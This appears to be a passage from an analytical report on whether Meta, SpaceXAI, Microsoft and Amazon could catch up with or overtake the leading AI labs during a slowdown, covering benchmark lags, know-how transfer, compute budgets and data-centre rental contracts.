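Companies also choose which results to publish. *Amazon Steps Forward* gives Amazon's figures for an earlier model, Nova 2 Pro, which matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. A different list of benchmarks could easily have reversed those results. In 2025 Meta ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 different from the one it released. SpaceXAI was more forthcoming last August, when it compared Grok with Claude Fable 5 on nine tests outside the Artificial Analysis index. SiliconANGLE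 reported that Grok won on only three.

Counting unreleased models could also lengthen the lags. If Anthropic's unreleased model from August was already as good as Muse Wonder Full, Meta was at least six weeks behind in October, not three. Meta may also have had a better model in-house, but the firms that are behind have more reason to release their best work quickly, because they have reputations to repair.

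The evidence is firmest for Meta and SpaceXAI, which have independent index scores. Even with a correction of a month or two, both would be within about four months of the leaders at release. The held-out tests suggest Amazon is about half a year behind. Microsoft's figures are too narrow for a good estimate.

### Whether the lags have shrunk since early 2025

SpaceXAI's lag grew and then shrank. It was near the front in early 2025, when Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) named xAI, OpenAI and Google as the leaders in frontier intelligence. By Epoch's figures, it was 2.8 months behind in July 2025 and 8.3 months behind in April 2026. By August 2026, it was 2.1 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The change of index could explain some of that drop, but hardly all of it, because Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the same version of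 the same index.

Meta's overall lag was about four months from April to July 2026 and had fallen to three weeks by October. Muse Spark was 3.9 months behind in April. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) scored that model at 51, effectively tied with OpenAI's four-month-old GPT-5.4. Meta released another version within a month, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored 1631 on a test of professional work, up from 1371 and above Claude Opus 4.8.

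The gaps between labs narrowed across the field over the same summer. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on the index in mid-July, up from two in early June. By August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) was describing SpaceX and Meta as back in AI's elite after a long time in the second tier.

If the leaders have sped up since the summer, as Amodei thinks, a lag in months can shrink even when the follower is no closer in capability. But the gaps in score have shrunk too, so the leaders' speed probably isn't the only reason for the shorter lags. In July the best Grok was 6 points behind the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Muse was 9 points behind. Grok 4.6 cut SpaceXAI's gap to 2 points in August, and Muse Wonder Full cut Meta's to 2 in October. The index changed between July and October,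 so Meta's two gaps aren't quite on the same scale, but a fall from 9 points to 2 is large enough that Meta very likely gained ground.

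## The difference between catching up and advancing the frontier

In October Meta reached a level that Anthropic had reached three weeks earlier. That lag measures how well Meta catches up, and a company can be very good at catching up without being able to advance the frontier. A follower already knows that a result is possible, usually knows which direction worked, and often knows a good deal about how it was done.

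In September 2024, for example, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before it answered. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and did not publish its training method, but it did publish charts showing that scores kept rising as reinforcement learning used more compute. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights model that reasoned in a similar way, with a paper on how to train such a model.

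The method made a large difference. The table uses figures that Kaplan published and 机器之心 lists. Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

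With the same loss as GPT-4o, o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts recent progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so if the two scales roughly match, one new method produced about a year's worth of progress. OpenAI had to find that method among the ideas that didn't work. If one idea in thirty works and each takes a team a week to test, the first lab should expect to search for about thirty weeks. A follower that knows which idea worked needs a week or two, plus the time to get the details right.

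The formula for drawing level used a single speed, f, for the follower, but it needs two, one for copying and one for discovery. In a made-up example, a company is three months behind, copies at the leaders' old speed and discovers at a quarter of that speed. If the leaders paused for a year, the company would draw level after three months and get a little over two months ahead in the remaining nine. If the leaders only slowed to half speed, it would catch up but never get ahead. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that a company could take the lead. The closer the company already is, the sooner its progress depends on discovery, and the lag is almost no evidence of how fast it can discover.

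### How know-how spreads

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are in published papers. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, in a result known as Chinchilla, that labs had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. But papers seldom include the data mix, the settings for a very large training run or the things that failed, and the leading labs now publish little about how they train their best models. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that it considers such details valuable.

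Some of the missing knowledge is about engineering. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and each run uses more of them. A lab may need a lot of new work just to use its chips as efficiently as it did last year, which looks like no progress from outside.

A pause would reduce the number of published papers only slightly, since the leading labs have already stopped publishing most of their methods. Universities and Chinese companies would keep publishing.

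With an open-weights model, a follower can examine the design and continue training from the finished parameters, which saves much of the cost of pre-training. The follower usually doesn't get the training data or the developer's reasons for choosing one design over another. Open models also tend to be behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weights model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. Such a model is useful to a company a year behind, but much less useful to Meta. If the leaders stopped, new open models would keep appearing, but their developers, like everyone else, would have lost the leaders' examples to follow.

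*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This saves the most effort where good answers are hard to find but easy to imitate. For example, the stronger model may have needed thousands of attempts during reinforcement learning to learn to fix a certain kind of bug, while the copying company gets a finished fix with one request.

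But the company gets answers only to the questions it thought to ask. The leading labs generally hide or summarise their models' raw reasoning, so it doesn't see most of the steps behind those answers. The labs also keep the tasks and scoring programs that produced the skill, and Anthropic has thousands of them, according to 机器之心. During a pause, distillation would work for as long as the leaders kept selling their models, but it would bring a company only to about the leaders' level. The company could go further by adding its own reinforcement learning, but it would then have to make new discoveries itself.

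Distillation can also make a follower look better at research than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models from its estimate of algorithmic progress, because much of a distilled model's ability may come from compute spent on a different model.

Hired researchers bring the knowledge that is hardest to get any other way, such as which ideas failed, which small-scale results to distrust, and what a large training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. They can't lawfully bring confidential code or data, and in a large lab one person knows only part of the method. Their knowledge also goes out of date, especially when progress is fast.

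Unlike the other channels, this one might widen in a slowdown, because researchers who disliked the slower pace could move to a company that hadn't slowed down. They might take some of the unused methods that Larsen and colleagues expect to pile up at the labs.

Finally, a rival can study products such as Claude or ChatGPT to learn what customers will pay for, how long an agent can work alone and which tasks have recently become possible. Prices and response times give hints about a model's size. None of this explains how to train the model, but it saves the rival from spending months on something that can't yet be done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he's right, leaders who stopped releasing better models would also slow their followers somewhat.

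### Better methods or more compute

If progress comes mostly from compute, a rich follower can take the lead by buying more of it, but money helps less if progress comes mostly from methods.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above that size. Compute would perhaps still be the most important resource, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

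The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but has now lowered that estimate and his estimate of the models' size. A rival that relied on outside estimates to plan its training runs could easily make the same overestimate.

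A company with 30,000 top-end chips could perform 10^26 operations in under six weeks. So the size of one training run probably won't stop a second-tier developer, but the developer would need to know what to do with the run.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with a simple equation:

C = k ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, and their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

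The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest. This estimate is rough, because the yearly gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold depending on the choice of Llama family.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The paper used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, among training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Training compute at the frontier had grown by a factor of about 5,000, while methods shared across the industry had cut the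 compute needed for a given score by a factor of only 7.5.

Much of the disagreement with Kaplan probably comes from when Mertens and colleagues' data ends. The best model at that point was GPT-4.5, which relied on an enormous pre-training run. On Anthropic's index it scored below o1, which OpenAI had released earlier on a weaker base model. A comparison that ends there will give compute most of the credit, and it misses nearly everything that labs have since done with reinforcement learning. For 2026, Kaplan's account is the better guide, though it covers only one company in detail.

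Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied where the algorithmic gains up to 2023 came from. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute they needed to make up for it. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. When they repeated the comparison at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of error and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one.

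When they extended these curves to the compute of 2023, the Transformer and the Chinchilla result together accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and Ergo has 1.1 trillion. But if it is even roughly right, most of those gains came from two ideas that Google and DeepMind published, and followers may not have access to the next such idea.

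Methods that work better at larger scale are also harder to copy. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It might multiply efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in one of 10^25. A company that tested it only on a small model would see almost no reason to adopt it. The second-tier developers can run larger tests, so this is less of a problem for them than for a start-up.

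### Whether followers would slow down with nobody to copy

The argument that they would slow sharply starts from the difference between catching up and advancing the frontier. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the compute needed to reach a level somebody else has already reached may fall about sixtyfold a year, ten times Ho and colleagues' central estimate for progress at the frontier. A commenter objects that the high figure depends on models like Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers, many people believe, used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Those models are easier to catch up with than GPT, Claude or Gemini.

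The objection makes the number less reliable, but it doesn't strengthen the followers' case much. If it's correct, xAI and Meta were further behind in methods than their scores suggested. xAI also progressed slowly after Grok 4, while it still had plenty to copy.

But good ideas don't seem to stay in one lab for long. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, going from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The companies measure loss on different data, so the levels aren't comparable, but both improved sharply in the same year without publishing how. Either they found similar improvements independently or one learned them from the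 other.

Both of those companies are leading labs, though. The best sign that a second-tier developer has made the same jump is Suleyman's claim about the efficiency of MAI-Base-2, but Microsoft has contractual access to OpenAI's methods.

A follower may not need a better base model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. They have the leading labs in mind, but Meta might be able to do the same with its stronger new base model.

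AI now does a lot of the research, which is another reason to expect followers to keep going. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic thought AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If a follower could buy the same help, it would need fewer brilliant researchers of its own.

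But the leading labs' standard terms may not allow this. They have long barred customers from training competing models on the labs' outputs, and Anthropic's commercial terms have also barred using its services to build a competing product. An engineer at a rival who asks Claude to speed up a data pipeline is in a grey area at best. Using Claude to score a rival model's attempts during training is plainly forbidden without a special agreement. These rules are hard to enforce against a few engineers but much easier to enforce against a company that sends millions of requests.

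Even with permission, a follower would be at a disadvantage, because the leading labs do research with models that customers can't buy. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's in-house index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

A follower can use its own models instead, but Amazon's Ergo scored less than half as high as Fable 5.2 on FrontierML, the test of machine-learning work that Amazon chose. It can also use open-weights models, which usually have much looser licences. If these trail closed models by six or seven months in research, as they do in cybersecurity, the best of them are now about as good at it as the closed models of early summer, which is roughly when Amodei thinks progress began to speed up. So a follower could get substantial help from AI without anyone's permission, but less than the leading labs get.

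Followers are therefore more likely to reach the leaders' present level than to move beyond it. During a long pause, a capable follower would probably still advance the frontier, but more slowly than the leaders had. If the leaders slowed down but kept working, the follower would be less likely to advance the frontier, because it would have to discover new methods faster than they did.

### Signs of research depth

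Research depth determines how much a company slows when it runs out of things to copy. Nobody can measure it directly, but a few signs help in estimating it.

One test of whether a company is advancing the frontier is whether other labs adopt methods it showed first. OpenAI passes this test with o1, and Google with the Transformer. Being first to release a product feature or scale up a known method is much weaker evidence.

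Any lab that tries new things at scale will have some failed or disappointing large runs, so one isn't a bad sign in itself. The lab's next move is more informative. GPT-4.5 was a huge model that o3 outscored within two months, but OpenAI had already found the method behind o3. A company that has to replace its leadership and rebuild from scratch after a bad run probably didn't have a second approach ready.

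A lab most needs to keep the people who have run large training jobs and know why earlier ones failed. It can survive losing stars if enough others know the work. Google lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper and was still back among the top three labs by the end of September, though both may well have done much of their share of the work before they left. The generation after Gemini 4 will be a better test of whether Google can do without them.

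Testing models on unseen tasks helps distinguish general ability from practice on familiar tests. Ergo kept up with the leaders on the public DeepSWE test but not on Amazon's held-out coding tasks. A model trained heavily on a stronger model's answers could show the same pattern, doing well on the kinds of questions its developer collected and worse on everything else.

Efficiency is a more misleading sign. In Mertens and colleagues' data, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. But Microsoft's models then were mostly small ones from the Phi series, trained largely on text that stronger models had written, so the number is poor evidence that Microsoft could lead at the frontier. Even after the regression allowed for the developer and the date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently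 as those near the bottom. One excellent model could therefore be a lucky result, and a second one on a new base model would be much better evidence of depth.

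## The computing power that the four firms have for their own models

Even excellent researchers need chips to test their ideas. The four firms own plenty, but they don't use all of them for their own models. According to Epoch AI, every data centre that set a new record for computing capacity from September 2024 to May 2026 belonged to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. But Anthropic was using the site that set the record most often, Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana.

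### From chips owned to chips for the model team

Some of the chips that a company owns may still be waiting for a building or a power supply. Of those in operation, the company may rent out many to other firms and use many more to choose ads, rank posts or run chatbots. Only the rest go to its own model team, and that is the number that matters for taking the lead.

In an invented example, a company owns a million chips and has 800,000 in operation. It rents out 500,000 and uses 200,000 for its existing products. The model team gets 100,000, a tenth of what the company owns. If the company buys another 200,000 chips and rents them all out, it spends a lot more, but the model team still has 100,000.

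Amazon's customers take AI chips about as fast as the company installs them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that Amazon was installing a chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 100,000 chips every 16 days. Jassy also said that customers were "gobbling it up".

Companies rarely disclose how many chips their model teams have, so outsiders have to start from spending and buildings and work inwards.

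### Spending and training sites

The table below gives the latest figures. Current power is Epoch AI's estimate from late November 2026, and planned power is from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both cover only the computing hardware, not cooling.

| Firm | Capital spending, 2026 | Signs for 2027 | Main training sites | Known share for own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
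| Meta | $135–145 billion | $121 billion due under existing contracts | Prometheus, 0.68 GW; Hyperion, 1.63 GW planned by 2028 | Undisclosed, but Meta is the only listed user of both sites |
| SpaceXAI (all of SpaceX) | about $70 billion, by analysts' estimates | Analysts expect $197 billion in 2028 | Colossus 2, 1.25 GW, with 1.53 GW planned by 2027; Colossus 1 | Undisclosed; Anthropic uses Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
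| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Faster growth from January to June | Fairwater Atlanta, 0.64 GW; Fairwater Wisconsin, 2.26 GW planned by 2028 | Undisclosed; OpenAI also uses both sites |
| Amazon | about $220 billion | "Significantly" more than in 2026 | New Carlisle (Trainium chips), 1.04 GW, with 1.93 GW planned by 2028 | Undisclosed; Anthropic is the only listed user |

The spending totals cover much more than AI chips. Amazon's includes robots and satellites, and SpaceX's $70 billion includes rockets and satellites. SpaceX published no full-year forecast with its October results, so its figure comes from analysts cited in Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). In the third quarter, though, $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in spending went to its AI segment, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion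 in Capex* (2026).

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the same quarter and added 24 data centres. About three quarters of the money went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Some were CPUs, general-purpose processors that do little of the arithmetic in training.

Meta spent $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion, up from about $700 billion in July. Some of the leases in that total don't start until 2036, and some of the money is for making headsets and smart glasses, so the $121 billion due in 2027 is a better guide to the near future. Three months earlier, the figure for 2027 was $82 billion.

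Spending on computing power takes a long time to produce usable capacity. Epoch's data from about June 2026 put Hyperion's capacity at zero on December 1 and at nearly five times that of Prometheus by the start of 2028. If the leading labs slowed tomorrow and sped up again next summer, the slowdown might well end before Hyperion made much difference. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some capacity from outside suppliers was late, and 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* reports that Microsoft now expects it in the first half of 2027.

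Power figures can also mislead. Meta calls Prometheus a gigawatt-scale site, while Epoch estimates that it has 0.68 GW before cooling and other overhead. Overhead usually adds 20 to 40 percent in Epoch's method, which brings the total to between 0.8 and 0.95 GW, roughly in line with Meta's description. (Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.) A site with more power can have less computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about a quarter more power than OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but a fifth less computing capacity, presumably because Amazon's Trainium chips do fewer operations per watt than the Nvidia chips in Abilene.

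Epoch therefore also counts in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can do up to about 10^15 operations a second. By this measure Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre that Epoch tracks, with 1,475,000. New Carlisle has 818,000, Prometheus 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta 769,000.

### One frontier-sized training run

Take 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they manage 40 percent of their top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in a day they perform

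100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

and they reach 10^26 in about 29 days. (The job would take fewer than half as many of Nvidia's newest chips.)

A sensible target for a training run is 10^26 FLOP, because Anthropic used less than that for most of its 2026 models. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4 percent of the capacity of Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta or Amazon's New Carlisle, and 2 percent of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $210 million, or 0.15 percent of Meta's capital spending this year.

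Amazon looks like the hardest case, since Epoch lists Anthropic as the only user of Amazon's New Carlisle data center. But Amazon installs one chip every 14 seconds, or 32,000 in about five days. Even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, about ten days of installations would be enough to match 32,000 H100s.

So all four firms have enough computing power for one frontier-sized pre-training run. Some frontier models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a run ten times that size would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Meta could still do that, but it would take more than 40 percent of Prometheus for three months, leaving noticeably less for everyone else who wanted to use the site.

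The calculation also assumes that the run works. A company that finds a serious fault two months in may have to repeat much of it.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

A lab doesn't know in advance which experiments will help. As a hypothetical example, if it runs 200 experiments, each one percent of the size of the final run, they use twice as much compute as the final run. A follower with nobody left to copy would need more experiments than before. If it had enough chips for the final run but few to spare for experiments, it could easily end up with a large, well-trained model based on last year's ideas.

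Reinforcement learning can also become very expensive. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. Now let the model try a million tasks 64 times each and write 100,000 tokens per attempt. The total is

10^6 × 64 × 10^5 × 8 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

which is only a twentieth of a 10^26 run. But if the tasks become long projects and each attempt takes a million tokens, the total is half of a 10^26 run. Chips are also usually less efficient at writing text than at pre-training, so the true cost in chip-hours is higher. Long tasks were one of Ergo's weakest areas, and more compute for this stage might be part of the remedy.

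Meta also needs computing power to serve the users of Muse, its personal agent. By October, about six weeks after its release, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of Meta's call with investors that month, reports that Muse uses so much computing power that Meta has not yet rolled it out worldwide. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects the company to run Muse at least ten times as efficiently within a year, and Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people. If the average user's habits stay the same, serving a hundred times as many users at ten times the efficiency would still take ten times the computing power that Muse uses today.

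Zuckerberg also described training as a large fixed cost. Once Meta has paid to train a top model, it makes sense to sell as much use of it as possible, to businesses as well as consumers. Those sales bring in money for more training in the long run, but at first they leave fewer chips for research.

### How the leading labs compare

A follower that wanted to keep advancing would need enough compute for years of this work, so we compare its compute with what the leading labs have. Epoch lists who uses many of the large sites, and the table below adds up its figures by company. The lower number counts capacity dated before June 2026, updated for the largest sites with the November estimates. The higher number adds expansions that Epoch expected by early December.

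| Company | Sites with no other listed user (million H100-equivalents) | Largest shared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.6–2.4 | None listed |
| Anthropic | 1.5–1.8 | Colossus 2 (1.5), with SpaceXAI and Cursor |
| OpenAI | 1.2–1.4 | Both Fairwater sites and Goodyear (1.4), with Microsoft |
| Meta | 0.9–1.6 | None listed |
| Microsoft | 0–0.2 | Both Fairwater sites and Goodyear (1.4), with OpenAI |
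| SpaceXAI | 0 | Colossus 2 (1.5), with Cursor and Anthropic |
| Amazon | 0 | None listed |

Meta has about as much computing power as the leading labs, while SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon have very little that is clearly their own. This is surprising for Amazon, which is spending more than any of the others, but it doesn't mean that Amazon's model team has no chips. Epoch AI says its data covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September, and Amazon must have trained Ergo somewhere. Its team most likely uses smaller sites, or parts of large ones that Epoch attributes to Anthropic.

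The numbers for Google and Meta probably overstate the computing power available to their model teams. Epoch lists Google as the owner of its sites but doesn't list a separate user, so Google's total includes chips it rents to cloud customers. Meta uses some of its chips for advertising and for choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram. These data centres also run below capacity, with power use averaging 60 to 80 percent of it because of idle time and maintenance.

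How much computing power SpaceXAI has for its own models depends on how it divides Colossus 2. If its own teams and Cursor's had only a quarter of the site, they would still have about 370,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than ten simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each over 90 days. That is a lot of compute for experiments, but well below what Anthropic has. With half the site, SpaceXAI would have nearly as much compute as all of Prometheus.

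Microsoft may have much more computing power of its own in late 2027. Epoch expected an extension of the Abilene site, where Microsoft is the owner and the only listed user, to reach about 740,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 and twice that by November. But "user" may just mean that Microsoft operates the computers, which it could still rent to cloud customers.

### Contested budgets inside the firms

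Even if all these numbers are right, the model teams might not get the chips, because other parts of the business want them too and often have paying customers waiting.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Amazon. In July 2026, 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* relayed a report that Amazon had stopped major development work on four of its Nova models, including the video and image generators. Amazon would keep them running for existing customers, but it was concentrating its engineers and limited compute on one team building a new flagship model. The report relied on unnamed insiders, and Amazon replied only that AI models remained among its most important work. If the report is right, a company spending $220 billion a year couldn't, or wouldn't, find enough chips and engineers for several model teams.

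The same decision also shows that Amazon's managers were evidently able to move resources to a project they cared about, since the company gave one team priority in July and unveiled Ergo in early December. Peter DeSantis runs both chip development and the AI group, which must make that easier. Ergo suggests that a cloud company can overcome internal competition for long enough to train one serious model. It doesn't show that Amazon could fund the hundreds of experiments behind the next new method, especially if it had to close other projects to get this far.

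Microsoft faces similar pressure. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood told analysts in October. While customers are waiting, Microsoft gives up revenue on every chip it assigns to its own researchers. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company has strained to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models.

SpaceX has come to depend on rent as well. If Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, its rent made up about half of the AI segment's $7.56 billion in revenue. SpaceXAI would give up a lot of money by taking those chips back, even if its contracts allowed it.

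These budgets could change quickly, though. If the leading labs paused, the other firms would have more to gain by passing them, and a chief executive who wanted to do so could move chips from products to research within weeks. Commitments already made to customers would limit this. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion in orders, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft by 2033, and Microsoft can't simply give the machines it needs for that contract to its own researchers.

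Meta has the most freedom here, since Epoch lists no outside user at any of its sites. It could delay the worldwide launch of Muse and give the spare chips to its researchers without breaking a contract with another AI lab. It is already developing a model larger than Muse Wonder. Meta is more likely to be limited by cash. Its free cash flow, the money left after expenses and investment, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over twelve months. Both companies can borrow, but their investors may lose patience if expensive models don't bring in money.

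All four firms therefore have enough computing power for one frontier-sized training run. Meta probably also has enough to do research on the scale of a leading lab, and SpaceXAI may too. For Microsoft and Amazon, that depends on how much computing power they would withhold from customers, and for how long.

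## Who controls the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the machines they use and rent the rest from companies that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI's capital spending was $46 million in one quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*).

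A slowdown could therefore backfire. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained less, they would need fewer chips. The owners could take back the spare chips and train their own models on them, which would speed up the firms that are behind. Whether that would happen depends mostly on the rental contracts. Many of Anthropic's terms became public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing.

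### What a landlord controls

Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre, and its staff can walk in and switch the machines off. But Amazon has sold the use of those machines to Anthropic, so while the contract lasts it can't lawfully run its own training there, even on machines Anthropic isn't using.

The power to end a contract early varies a lot. SpaceX will soon be able to end its leases to Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Amazon's contract with Anthropic runs to 2036, and the only reported early exit lets Anthropic leave if Amazon breaks the terms. Amazon could presumably act if Anthropic stopped paying. When a contract expires, the company that owns the computers can refuse to renew it.

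Renting computers to a lab does not give a cloud company the lab's trained models. A model's weights are files that belong to the lab, which would normally encrypt them and delete its copies when it leaves. The cloud company might be able to steal weights from a running machine, but it would then have trouble keeping its other customers. It can learn about how the lab works without stealing anything. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models come from a separate licence, not from owning the data centres.

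### Who rents from whom

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power, of which OpenAI has $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. The table below combines that tally with Anthropic's contract terms as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

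| Landlord | Tenant | Size and dates | Reported ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $250 billion, agreed October 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| Amazon | Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's breach |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About $138 billion | Undisclosed |
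| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, May 2026 into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's breach |
| Oracle | OpenAI | About $300 billion | Undisclosed |

These sizes aren't strictly comparable, since some are minimums and SpaceX's is a maximum. The figure for Amazon and OpenAI is Amazon's $248 billion from both labs minus Anthropic's minimum. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders know much less about which commitments it could get out of.

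Google matters less for this argument because it is itself one of the three leading labs. If all three slowed, chips that Anthropic stopped renting from Google would return to a company that had also slowed.

Oracle and smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda don't train frontier models, but they would look for new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. The biggest buyers after those two labs in AIStockWire's tally are Microsoft, with $70.9 billion, and Meta, with $65.2 billion. Meta could therefore gain chips from a slowdown even though it doesn't rent computers to either lab.

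### The Colossus lease, step by step

The SpaceX lease is the most useful one to follow, because a second-tier developer could get those chips back soonest.

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's prospectus in June described a larger deal, with about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Some accounts wrongly place all 325,000 in Colossus 2. After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

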